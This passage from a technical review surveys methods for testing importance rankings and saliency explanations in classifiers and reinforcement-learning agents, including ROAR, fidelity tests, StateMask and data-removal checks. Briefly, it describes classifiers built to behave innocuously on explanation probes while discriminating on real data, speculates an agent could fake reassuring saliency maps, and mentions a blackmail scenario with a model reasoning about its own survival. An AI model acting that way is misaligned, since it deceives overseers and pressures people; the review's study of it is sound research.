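The best-known argument about this problem comes from image classification, where researchers often tested a saliency method by blanking the pixels it ranked highest and measuring the fall in accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that without retraining, nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because the blanking removed useful information or because the classifier had never seen images like the blanked ones. Their alternative, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), blanks the top-ranked pixels in both the training and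 test images and trains a new classifier from scratch.

They showed how large the difference could be by blanking a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained classifier reached 63.53%. By the formula above, missing information accounts for about 13 points of the fall and extrapolation for the other 63.

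Hooker and colleagues also built a dataset in which only four of 16 features carried information about the label, and tested the worst possible importance ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative features, but when they retrained it, accuracy held until they began removing the informative ones.

In this dataset, all 16 features share a source of noise, and the best linear model uses the 12 features without signal to estimate that noise and subtract it. The original model therefore did rely on those 12 features, and retraining shows only that a new model could manage without them.

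Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise a similar objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, but for a different reason. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the prediction to change, and that a model familiar with the perturbed input would be a different model. They object instead that explanations based on unfamiliar inputs are "socially misaligned", meaning that they convey something other than what people expect. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends heavily on arbitrary factors such as the random seed.

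One example is a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, an analyst replaces the word with a special mask symbol. Every word then becomes the same input, which never appeared in the classification training, so every explanation depends on an output that the training data did not determine.

Hase and colleagues tested five ways of removing words, using two language models and two text-classification datasets. They removed the same randomly chosen words with each method and treated a smaller fall in accuracy as a sign of more familiar inputs. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask symbol or made the network ignore the missing positions. Averaging over replacement words from a generative model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. But plausible replacement words can also change a sentence's meaning, so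 accuracy is an imperfect measure of familiarity.

They then trained new models on ordinary texts and on copies with most of their words removed at random. This raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points on perturbed texts and lowered it by 0.7 points on ordinary ones. It also changed the scores of explanations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, removing the words selected by a random search lowered confidence by 55.8 points in an ordinary model, but by only 31.6 points in a model trained on incomplete texts.

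These experiments used image and text classifiers, whose outputs don't affect their next input. Retraining an agent also changes which states it visits, so the new policy may never reach a state that was important to the original one.

By 2026, the debate had shifted towards stating assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, classify explanation methods by choices such as the reference input and the distribution of perturbations. They agree that unrealistic inputs force a model to extrapolate, and still consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests. But they argue that every importance score depends on such choices. Two methods that disagree may therefore be measuring different things. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

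Slack and colleagues attacked two popular explanation methods by building classifiers that discriminated on real data but behaved innocuously on the artificial inputs those methods use. In principle, an agent whose policy responds differently to blurred frames could likewise produce reassuring saliency maps that don't reflect its normal behaviour.

### What the remedies cost

A generative model can fill a gap with something plausible, such as background where an enemy stood. Sarpong and Commey point out that this adds another model to verify. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) write in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that generated images take a long time to compute and may be out-of-distribution even when they look realistic. The score compares the original object with its replacement, so a generator that replaces one enemy with another would hide the enemy's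 importance.

Training on perturbed inputs makes them familiar to the agent, but the analyst then has to explain the newly trained model or assume that it works like the old one. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, reduce the amount of training by fine-tuning one copy of the model on random masks and using it to test every explanation method. They never remove more of the input in a test than they did in fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning removed up to 100 pixels and an explanation marks 400 as important, each test removes a random 100 of those 400. In their experiments, tests that used ordinary removal sometimes gave completely random explanations higher scores than correct ones.

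To help agents handle unfamiliar states, Lan and colleagues started some training episodes from points in the agent's earlier runs. In most settings, this cut the SAC agents' failure rate after a takeover by a factor of more than three, without reducing normal performance. The method requires a simulator that can return to those points. It also produces a new agent, so it does not help explain one already in use.

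Retraining after removal takes the most computation, because every ranking needs its own new model. Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers for each combination of dataset, explanation method and amount removed. The new model can also learn from the shape of the removed area. If an accurate saliency map covers a bird and the analyst blanks those pixels, the blank area still has the bird's outline. The new classifier can learn to recognise that outline, so its accuracy stays high and the map wrongly appears poor.

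In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) discuss this leak and two other problems. ROAR's results depend on the coordinates used to describe the data, and it removes each pixel completely or not at all, so it can miss differences between maps that give the same pixels different weights. GOAR instead shifts the whole image in the direction opposite to the explanation. The shift can leave a new pattern that reveals the class, so the method adds a little noise and uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to restore a realistic image. GOAR still requires retraining the classifier, which adds to the computation needed for the diffusion model.

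A saliency method can also score well on ROAR by marking compact regions. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before testing them. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. On a set of bird photographs, a classifier retrained after half of each image's pixels were blanked at random reached 71.0% accuracy, compared with 28.2% when the blanked half was one random block.

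Editing the simulator's state avoids both artificial patches and impossible combinations, but it requires a simulator built for such edits, like the *Toybox* (2019) versions of Atari games. Atrey and colleagues warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which unintentionally change other relevant things. For example, teleporting the player away from an enemy also changes the player's distance from everything else. The agent may still never reach the edited state in normal play.

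Drawing the perturbation from the agent's own policy keeps the new step plausible in its context, but limits the test to alternatives the agent might choose. Forcing an action, as Shah's replay program allows, tests more alternatives but again risks putting the agent in an unfamiliar context.

Resampling can also underestimate a step's importance if the model restores the step later. To avoid this, Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, ordinary resampling gave similar scores to every kind of sentence, but under the stricter procedure, sentences that formed a plan stood out as important. Statements about the model's own survival took only one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision.

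### The case for ranking unfamiliar states

In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget and colleagues consider the ability to rank seldom-visited states especially important for understanding how the policy behaves in unfamiliar surroundings. They therefore see an advantage in states that others treat as contamination.

This argument is strong for agents that may have to act outside their usual routes. Lan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that takes over from a human mid-journey. The system can't choose the state it starts from, so frequent failures from unfamiliar states reflect a weakness in the system rather than an error in the test. The simulator also calculates the true consequences of actions in those states, so only the policy is extrapolating.

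The argument is weaker for a black patch, unless a blocked camera is a realistic risk. It is weaker still for an unfamiliar reward model score, because the score is the outcome being measured. Strange inputs can still show how a network works, as the edited grids did for Michaud and colleagues. An analyst can keep unfamiliar states but rank them separately, so that a state the agent visits in every run is not ranked against one it reached only after several random actions.

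### Checks for an existing ranking

One check is to repeat the ranking with a different perturbation and compare the two rankings, for example with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of states that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Five states make ten pairs, so eight agreements and two disagreements give a tau of 0.6.

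Huber and colleagues tested saliency maps with two fills, black and random. Low agreement between the rankings from different perturbations shows that the ranking depends on the choice of perturbation, but high agreement is reassuring only if the perturbations have different flaws. Black and grey patches may both resemble an object, whereas a blur and an average image are less likely to share a flaw. When actions are replaced, disagreement may be legitimate, because random and worst-case actions measure different risks.

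An analyst can estimate how much of an importance score comes from the perturbation procedure itself by testing a null perturbation, a change that should have no effect. Examples include blurring empty background, rewording a sentence without changing its meaning, and reloading a saved game and letting the policy choose its usual action. If these changes score nearly as high as the real perturbations, the importance ranking is not trustworthy. Choosing a null perturbation takes care, because a change that looks meaningless to a person, such as mirroring a Breakout scene, may matter to a policy that depends on screen position.

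Hameed and colleagues use two related controls for models of tabular data. They add four features of random noise and distrust any feature that ranks below the highest-ranked noise feature. They also train a model on shuffled labels. When perturbation makes another model perform worse than this one, they suspect that the perturbed inputs are unlike its training data. The equivalent for an agent is a policy trained without any observations. If hiding part of the screen leaves the agent with a lower return than this blind policy, missing information can't explain the whole loss.

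The remaining check measures how typical the perturbed inputs are. Qiu and colleagues calculate an "inlier score" based on how closely an image's internal representation matches the classes the network was trained to recognise. An image that matches at least as closely as the original scores 1, and one that matches no better than a completely grey image scores 0. If the original's similarity is 0.9 and the grey image's is 0.3, a perturbed image at 0.6 scores 0.5. They multiply the network's output by this score, so atypical images count for less in the saliency map.

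An analyst could measure how far the agent's representation of a perturbed observation is from its representations of observations in ordinary runs. When the perturbation replaces actions, a low Q-value afterward gives some warning that the agent may fail. In the humanoid takeovers between SAC agents, the Q-value averaged 103 in states where the new agent later failed and 305 in states where it succeeded. If the top-ranked states are mostly those with the least typical perturbed inputs, the analyst can check whether the ranking holds among states whose perturbed inputs are similarly typical.

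## Checking a ranking by overriding or keeping the top-ranked decisions

A ranking can pass all of these checks and still put the wrong decisions first. To test it against task performance, an analyst runs the agent again and overrides some of its decisions based on their rank. In one test, the analyst overrides the top-ranked decisions, and the return should change sharply if the ranking is right. In the opposite test, the analyst keeps the agent's own actions only at those decisions and overrides all the others, and the return should stay close to its original value. These tests correspond to the deletion and insertion tests for saliency maps, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes for image classifiers.

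A ranking can pass one test and fail the other. In the two-key tasks described earlier, for example, a ranking might put only the first pick-up at the top. If the analyst overrides that decision, the agent walks past the key.

| Task | Return after overriding the top decision | Return after keeping only the top decision |
|---|---|---|
| One key is enough | 10 | 10 |
| Both keys are needed | 0 | 0 |

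When one key is enough, the ranking passes the keep test but fails the override test, because the agent still picks up the second key. When the door needs both keys, the results reverse. The override test shows whether the agent needs the chosen decisions, and the keep test shows whether those decisions are enough on their own.

### Overriding the top-ranked steps

Guo and colleagues introduced an override test called the fidelity test along with EDGE, and Cheng and colleagues used it to evaluate StateMask. For each recorded episode, it works as follows:

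1. Score every step and take the top K percent.
2. Find the longest unbroken run of steps within that group. Call its length l.
3. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of the run.
4. Take random actions for l steps.
5. Let the agent's policy finish the episode, and record the change in reward, d.

The result is

fidelity score = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L)

where d_max is the largest possible change in reward and L is the length of the episode. A higher score is better. Guo and colleagues originally used the opposite sign.

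The second term adjusts for the amount of interference. If the run covers 10% of the episode and the random actions change the reward by half of its possible range, the score is 1.61, using natural logarithms. If they change it by 10% of the range, the score is 0. The score doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so finding a mistake counts as much as finding a good decision.

The adjustment can favour a ranking whose top steps are scattered. Suppose two methods each pick 10 steps from an episode of 100. The first picks 10 in a row, and overriding them changes the reward by 40% of the range, for a score of 1.39. The second picks 10 isolated steps, so the test overrides only one of them and leaves nine untested. If that override changes the reward by 5% of the range, the second method scores 1.61, higher than the first even though the effect is an eighth as large.

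In RICE, Cheng and colleagues instead slide a window along the episode and override the steps where the average importance is highest. If every method uses the same window length, the length term no longer affects the comparison. They also use the average change in reward as d, which helps in win-or-lose games, where overriding those steps often leaves the reward unchanged and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

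The StateMask experiments covered ten environments, from balancing a pole to StarCraft II. For each agent, Cheng and colleagues scored 500 episodes with K set to 10, 20, 30 and 40, and repeated the experiment three times. They compared StateMask with EDGE, the expected return from each state, and the lazy gap. StateMask had the highest fidelity score in every environment at every setting. Its lead over EDGE was large in StarCraft II and DouDizhu, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long episodes. StateMask also scored highest for weaker agents in four games, where three of the agents were halfway through training.

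The other two methods were easier to beat. Expected return can't rank decisions on a route that the agent follows reliably, as the corridor map showed. The lazy gap requires Q-values, which had to be approximated for agents that did not provide them. The researchers did not test a random ranking, which would have shown how much each method improves on chance.

A later comparison by Maliha and Hougen found a different order. When they randomised the actions that each method marked as critical, reward fell more for EDGE than for StateMask in all four games. In Pong, the drops were 13.1% for EDGE and 12.4% for StateMask. But this is weak evidence against the StateMask result, because their results contain unexplained problems. On each of two other measures, StateMask has the same score in all four games. They also describe their own method's drop in reward as the smallest, although it is the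 largest in their table.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare, even when they share a name. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) breaks such tests into the comparisons they make, the way they assess each comparison, and the rule that combines the results. The StateMask and RICE tests make different comparisons because they override different steps. Maliha and Hougen assess the result as a percentage drop in reward, without adjusting for length.

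### Keeping only the top-ranked decisions

StateMask's training objective, which limits the gap between the masked and original agents' returns, is a form of the keep test. Cheng and colleagues report an average gap of 5.17% of the original return across the ten environments and a maximum of 14.98%, in DouDizhu.

A small error is good evidence for a ranking only if the network also masked many steps, making the agent act randomly at them, because a network that never masks anything has an error of zero. The two smallest errors were 0.00% in CartPole and 0.40% in StarCraft II, which are both among the five games in which the training objective did not reward masking.

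Pouget and colleagues ran a more informative version in *Ranking Policy Decisions*. They built "pruned" policies, which follow the original policy in the top-ranked states and repeat the previous action everywhere else. They restored the original policy's actions in states in order of rank until the pruned policy recovered 90% of the original performance. The table gives the share of states restored and the share of steps at which the pruned policy used the original policy's action.

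| Environment | States, ranked (%) | States, random order (%) | Steps, ranked (%) | Steps, random order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31 | 65 | 22 | 69 |
| Pong | 21 | 79 | 42 | 78 |
| Breakout | 10 | 100 | 54 | 99 |
| Breakout, ball and paddle positions only | 40 | 85 | 41 | 81 |
| Seaquest | 48 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Phoenix | 30 | 92 | 97 | 92 |
| StarGunner | 40 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The share of steps at which a pruned policy makes its own decision is a better measure of pruning than the share of states, because an agent visits some states far more often than others. In StarGunner, pruning removes the policy's decisions in 60% of the states, but the agent rarely visits them. The pruned policy still makes its own decision at 99% of steps, so pruning has barely simplified it. The total number of states also includes those the agent reached only because mutated decisions took it off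 its usual route. Leaving them out makes a pruned policy look simpler without changing much of what the agent does.

Ranking states by how often the agent visits them benefits from this weakness. Pouget and colleagues found that this ranking looked good when measured by the share of states where the pruned policy keeps the original decision, but much worse when measured by the share of steps, because keeping the most common states lets the pruned policy follow the original nearly all the time.

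The two Breakout rows show the same effect. The first groups states by a small, coarse version of the game frame, and the second by the positions of the ball and paddle. The second ranking needs four times the share of states, but it is better by the measure that matters, because the agent follows the original policy at only 41% of steps instead of 54%.

The Atari results are mixed. In six of the 23 games, the pruned policy never reached the 90% mark, even after Pouget and colleagues restored the original policy's actions in every state they had ranked. The ranking runs had missed too many of the states that the agent later encountered, where the pruned policy uses the default action. In 13 of the other 17 games, the pruned policy used the original policy's action in at least 84% of steps. In Phoenix, the ranking did slightly worse than a random order.

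A high share of steps doesn't always mean the ranking is poor. The game may require a new decision at almost every step, or "repeat the previous action" may be a bad default for it. The results make the ranking look slightly better than it is, because Pouget and colleagues used four scoring formulas and took the best result at each point.

### Retraining from critical steps

If a ranking identifies the decisions that made an agent lose, more practice at those decisions should improve the agent. Cheng and colleagues tested this in seven games where the agent had room to improve, by replaying episodes to the start of the most critical run of steps and continuing training from there. In the six games that they measured by win rate, training from the steps StateMask selected raised the rate by between 0.47 percentage points in DouDizhu and 2.47 in Tic-Tac-Toe. StateMask gave the largest gain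 of the methods compared in every game, but the margin was sometimes small. In Connect 4, the gain was 2.40 points with StateMask and 2.00 with EDGE.

These gains are small. The 1.87 percentage points in Pong correspond to about nine extra wins in 500 games. The reported standard deviation is 0.12 points, which is less than one game. At a win rate of about 90%, independent batches of 500 games would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the three repeats probably shared most of their starting conditions. The improvement might be smaller or larger in new games.

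Which methods do better also depends on how the researchers use the critical steps. An older repair technique searches for better actions at critical steps and stores them in a lookup table. In one wrestling-like game, this technique raised the win rate by 0.25 points with StateMask's ranking and by 0.75 points with the ranking from expected return. In a penalty shoot-out between two simulated robots, it gave no improvement with any ranking.

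RICE provides a better test because Cheng and colleagues included randomly chosen states for comparison. They kept the retraining method the same and changed only how they chose the "critical" states from which some training episodes start. The table shows average final rewards for five of their eight main tasks.

| Task | Before retraining | Random states | States ranked by RICE | Share of RICE's gain from random states |
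|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 3,559 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | 2,024 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 33% |
| Autonomous driving | 10.3 | 11.7 | 17.0 | 21% |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 | None (reward fell) |

In the four simulated robot tasks, random states gave 86% to 94% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from the retraining method, including its reward for exploring unfamiliar states. The ranking mattered much more in the four applied tasks, where random states gave at most 42% of the improvement. StateMask's original ranking did almost as well as RICE's in every task, which fits their similar fidelity scores.

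A ranking can be correct and still fail this test. When Cheng and colleagues used RICE's ranking with the older StateMask method, which starts training only from critical states, the driving agent's reward fell from 10.3 to 7.6. The states came from the same ranking as before, so the retraining method caused the drop. Cheng and colleagues also point out that an agent may already have learned the best action in a critical state. For example, more practice on the bridge can't help an agent that always crosses it safely.

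Retraining also depends on the original agent having visited useful states. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) criticises both StateMask and RICE for relying on a policy that is already developed enough. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that RICE does not work well if the agent has seen very little of the environment. The StateMask results on half-trained agents suggest that its rankings are still useful somewhat earlier in training.

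In a further test of use, disrupting the agent at top-ranked steps generally reduced performance more with StateMask's ranking than with the alternatives.

### Asking people which ranking looks right

Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of the penalty shoot-out with each method's critical steps highlighted, and asked them to choose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask was chosen by 71% for a near-optimal agent and 59% for a weaker one. The participants were a convenience sample, and 29% were experts in explainable reinforcement learning or had published on it.

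Matching people's intuition is different from fidelity. The participants knew how a penalty kick should work, but the agent may have learned something else. If the agent lost games because of an odd movement long before the kick, an accurate ranking would highlight that movement. Most viewers would think that ranking was wrong, but would accept one from a method that always highlighted the kick, whatever the agent had learned.

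In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 participants explanations of each agent's decisions, asked them to identify its goal, and compared their answers with the actual goal. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

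Participants were right 53.0% of the time with a video of similar moments from the agent's training, 34.9% with a forecast of its rewards, 28.7% with a description of its next action, and 22.5% with SARFA saliency maps. With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Participants' ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood each explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With the action descriptions, participants were less accurate when they felt more confident. None of these explanations ranks states, but the results are a good reason not to treat a preference vote as evidence of accuracy.

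### When the test resembles the method

The fidelity test favours StateMask because it measures the harm from random actions, and StateMask is trained to find the steps where random actions do little harm. EDGE learns from recordings of the agent's normal behaviour, so its training doesn't include the effects of random actions. StateMask's advantage is legitimate if the analyst wants to know where random errors would matter, but it doesn't show that StateMask is better at finding importance in any other sense.

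A ranking built to find the most dangerous moments would correctly put the bridge, where only one of the ten actions is fatal, ahead of the junction. But the fidelity test would give that ranking a lower score, because random actions do more harm on average at the junction.

The pruned policies in *Ranking Policy Decisions* have a similar problem, since they use the same default action as the runs that produced the ranking. Pouget and colleagues repeated their experiments with random actions as the default, and most results were similar or slightly worse. But they used random actions for both the ranking and the test. Ranking states with one default and pruning with the other would be a harder and more useful check.

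*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) takes this overlap further in image research, with a method that directly optimises the insertion and deletion scores researchers use to judge saliency maps. It evaluates the maps with two kinds of perturbation because the scores are sensitive to that choice. Analysts can likewise test a ranking of states with random actions, repeated actions and the worst available actions. A ranking that does well only with the perturbation used to build it measures importance only under that perturbation.

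### Missed states

Grushin and colleagues point out that earlier tests mostly penalise false positives (states that rank high but have little effect) and tend to ignore false negatives (states that rank low but have a large effect). Detecting false negatives requires measuring what happens in the low-ranked states, for example with true criticality.

Suppose two rankings of the corridor map both put the bridge first, but one puts the junction second and the other puts it last. A test that overrides only the top-ranked decision gives both rankings the same loss of 5, so it doesn't penalize the ranking that puts the junction last.

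The keep test can detect the omission. In this test, the agent keeps its own actions at the top two decisions and acts randomly elsewhere. With the first ranking, it still earns the full return of 10. With the second, it keeps its actions at the bridge and a corridor cell but acts randomly at the junction, and its return averages 8. However, the test can miss false alarms, because adding unimportant steps to the list never lowers this agent's return. Keeping every step preserves the full return, so an analyst has to report the share of steps kept along with the return.

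If the right answers are known, one score can penalise both misses and false alarms. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) trains a model to find mistakes in the runs of other agents. On failed runs, its step score is the share of correct steps that the model does not flag, multiplied by the share of mistakes that it does flag. Suppose a run of 20 steps contains two mistakes. Flagging nothing or flagging everything scores 0, while catching one mistake with no false alarms scores 0.5.

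*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) measures the two errors separately. A language model reads an explanation and uses it to predict how the explained model will behave in edited situations. The benchmark then runs the explained model to check those predictions. The faithfulness score measures precision, or how often the explanation's claims are correct. An explanation could score well by making only a few safe claims, so the benchmark also rates how much useful information the explanation contains.

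### Cases with a planted answer

An analyst can avoid both circular tests and missed states by building a task in which the important steps are known in advance, like the synthetic processes Shah used to test replay. The task's design, rather than another perturbation, then determines which steps are important, and the analyst can count every important step the ranking leaves out.

*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a task of this kind. An agent walks nine steps to a key, picks it up, walks nine more steps to a door and opens it. The paper defines critical states as those where changing the policy improves performance most. It scores each state by how far the adjusted policy's action probabilities differ from the starting policy's. The peaks in these scores lined up with the peaks in the correct scores. Under this definition,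 which states are critical depends on the starting policy as well as the task, so a walking step becomes critical if the starting policy tends to get it wrong.

A researcher can also plant a fault in the agent. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Olson and colleagues hid the ship's position from an agent that plays Space Invaders. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% after they saw examples of how the agent's choices would change in altered states.

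Rachum and colleagues propose to turn this approach into a benchmark called EvalXRL. Their planned faults include a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes the agent short-sighted, and a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. A language model that writes code receives the faulty agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair the agent. It can use the method repeatedly to test its ideas about the fault. The repair score is

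(performance after repair − performance when faulty) / (performance without the fault − performance when faulty)

If the faulty agent scores 40, the fault-free agent 100 and the repaired agent 85, the repair score is 0.75. As a control, the same language model attempts the repair without any explanation method. If the agent it repairs then scores 70, for a repair score of 0.5, the method's contribution is only the difference of 0.25. Another control gives the model a plain description of the fault, to show how much of the difficulty lies in the repair itself.

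In August 2026 the benchmark was still a design, with no results. Rachum and colleagues predict that some methods will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that did not cause the fault. A state ranking could easily do this. In the short-sighted agent, for example, it might correctly highlight the moment when the agent turns towards a small nearby treasure, although the fault lies in the training settings. The repair score would measure how useful the ranking was to the programmer, so a correct ranking could still score low.

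## Checking a ranking by removing states from the training data

Overriding decisions tests a ranking on an agent that has finished training. Zhang and Kashima test theirs on an agent that has yet to learn. They remove the top-ranked states from a set of expert demonstrations, train a new agent on the rest and measure how much worse it performs:

1. Score every state-action pair in the demonstrations and sort the pairs from highest to lowest.
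2. Remove the top 10%.
3. Mark the pair just before each removed pair as the end of an episode, so that the data contain no jump across the gap.
4. Train a new agent on the remaining pairs by behavioural cloning and measure its return.
5. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and 40% removed.

The better ranking is the one that lowers the return more for the same amount of data removed. The procedure works with any non-negative score. Zhang and Kashima used the absolute weights that their reward framework assigns to states.

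Step 3 makes no difference to a cloning agent that receives one state at a time, because the agent learns each state-action pair separately. Step 3 would matter to a learner that also uses the next state, as Q-learning does.

### Why expert data, cloning and two baselines

Zhang and Kashima count a state as important if it is indispensable to expert demonstrations. They decided against measuring importance by how often a state appears, because the states that decide a task, such as the goal of a maze, may be rare. Asking experts to label the critical states would take too much work.

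They use only expert data because other recordings contain wrong decisions. Removing those decisions could improve the new agent, in which case the change in return would no longer measure importance in the intended sense.

*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to estimate how much progress a robot makes in two seconds, then removes near-duplicate steps and steps where the estimate falls well short of the time elapsed. On demonstrations from people of varying skill, removing 29.6% of the steps raised the success rate by 5.4 percentage points. On a mixture of robot behaviour and human corrections, removing 7.9% raised it by 32.9 points. Across the paper's benchmarks, removing the same share of steps at random gave results that were on average 16.1 points lower than *SCIZOR*'s.

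*A Snapshot of Influence* describes removing the records of an agent's own experience that had a harmful estimated effect from one round of PPO training, then repeating the round from the same starting point. This consistently raised the return.

The check used only expert data. The Atari recordings that Zhang and Kashima used included no expert demonstrations, so the check left out the Atari games and covered only four simulated robots from D4RL, a standard collection of recordings.

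They chose cloning because it uses no rewards, so errors in a learned reward function can't affect the result. Reinforcement learning on D4RL would also be a poor test. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi et al., 2025) cites evidence that agents can earn high returns on D4RL even with incorrect rewards.

Cloning also keeps the rest of the dataset fixed. An agent that learns online collects its own data, so removing one record can change what it collects later, as *RL-IF* (2026) explains. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals that are the same for a fixed dataset but differ once the learner affects its future data.

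The first baseline removes pairs at random to show how much the amount of data matters. The second removes the pairs with the largest absolute rewards under the learned reward function, which tests whether the weights provide information beyond the rewards.

### Results on four simulated robots

Removing states at random had almost no effect on the return, but removing them by weight lowered it in all four tasks. In three of those tasks, the drop was already significant with 10% removed.

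| Task | Random removal of 40% | Removal by weight | Removal by absolute reward, main text | Removal by absolute reward, figure caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | No loss | Falls at 10% | Little effect | Effective |
| Walker2d | No loss | Falls at 10% | Little effect | Effective |
| Hopper | No loss | Falls at 10% | Effective after 20% | Not effective |
| Ant | About 10% loss | Falls | Not discussed | Not effective |

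The last two columns contradict each other. Zhang and Kashima write in the main text that removal by absolute reward has little effect on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but in the caption they write that it works only on those two tasks. The main text fits the rest of the paper better, since they go on to explain why states with large rewards are dispensable and conclude that the weights are the better guide.

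Their explanation is that large rewards may mark the completion of a task rather than the decisions that led to it. This explanation fits a maze better than these four tasks, which reward the robot at every step for moving forward.

Absolute reward may also be an easy baseline to beat. In a robot task, Gao and colleagues found that a standard reward model's predictions barely varied within each clip, which would make a ranking by reward close to arbitrary. The ranking also changes if a constant is added to every reward, and comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine that constant. For example, subtracting 2 from rewards of −1, 0 and 2 moves the third from first place to last. The penalty on weights probably limits how much the constant can vary in Zhang and Kashima's model, because it favours rewards near zero for most states.

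### Gaps in the data

Zhang and Kashima argue that a smaller dataset can't explain the fall in return, because agents trained on a random 60% of the data did about as well as before. Their conclusion about the amount of data is reasonable, but they do not discuss how removing states by weight leaves a different pattern of gaps than removing them at random.

One reason is that their training penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring states, so high-ranked states tend to come in unbroken stretches. Suppose a cloned agent can still choose the right action in a removed state if the data contain another state from the same demonstration within two steps. Removing 40% of the steps at random deletes a state and its four nearest neighbours only 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If the 40% is removed in stretches of 20 steps, the middle 16 steps of each stretch, or 32% of the data, have no remaining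 neighbour within two steps.

A fairer control would remove random stretches of the same lengths as those the ranking removes. Even that control may be unfair, because the weight depends only on the state, and similar states tend to get similar weights. A walking robot repeats roughly the same movements in every stride, so removal by weight could delete the same part of every stride in every demonstration, while random stretches would fall on different parts.

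Suppose a stride has ten equally difficult phases of five steps each, and the demonstrations contain 1,000 strides. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each completed stride, up to 20. If the data cover every phase, the cloned agent never falls. If one phase is missing, the agent has a 10% chance of falling during each stride, and a fall ends the run.

| Data removed | Examples left of each step in the least-covered phase | Average return |
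|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 |
| 40%, single steps at random | About 600 | 20 |
| 10%, five-step stretches at random | About 900 | 20 |
| 10%, every example of the top-ranked phase | 0 | 7.9 |
| 10%, every example of any other phase | 0 | 7.9 |

The last two returns are 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰. A ranking that picked its top phase at random would cut the return by 60% and easily beat both random controls. To rule this out, an analyst could group similar states and remove randomly chosen groups that add up to the same amount of data.

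Removal by absolute reward is a partial control of this kind, since the learned reward also depends only on the state, so the contradiction between the text and the caption matters. If the text is right, deleting 40% of the data by absolute reward did little harm to HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which suggests that the weights identify more than just states whose removal leaves gaps. If the caption is right, that evidence disappears. The control is imperfect in either case, because the smoothness penalty applies to the weights and not directly to the rewards.

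### Errors that compound

A gap in the training data can also cause errors far from the removed states. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, notes that a cloned agent's errors compound because they take it into states outside its training data, where it is likely to make more errors. The fall in return includes these later errors, so a large fall does not mean that one wrong action in a removed state would by itself greatly reduce the return.

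An experiment by Ciftci and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. Robot policies trained on a random quarter of the demonstrated states had an average success rate of 47.0%, close to the result with the full data. When the quarter favoured states close to the object, the average success rate was only 2.5%.

The second selection left out most of the forgiving states in which the arm moves towards the object, so the new policy had little data on how to reach it. If an analyst had ranked those states first and run Zhang and Kashima's test, the states would have looked like some of the most important in the dataset.

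Random removal also reduced success at inserting a peg, from 26% with the full data to 14% with a random quarter of it.

### Estimating the effect of each demonstration

Retraining an agent for every possible removal takes too much computation, so many researchers estimate the effect instead. *TUCO* (2026) describes an influence function as an estimate of how a model's performance would change if one training example had slightly more weight.

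Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, extend this from single predictions to whole robot tasks. They run the trained policy several times and record each run's result R as 1 for success or −1 for failure. For each action in a run, they estimate how much more likely it would become if a demonstrated state-action pair had more weight in training. The influence of a demonstration is then

average over runs of (R / H) × (sum of its pairs' effects on the run's actions)

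where H is the length of a run. A demonstration scores high if it makes the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. With n demonstrations in the dataset, removing one should change the expected result by about −influence / n.

The effect of removal varied widely between tasks. In a task that involved lifting an object, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance. In a task called Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. The size of the fall in return therefore depends partly on how much the remaining data repeats what the analyst removed.

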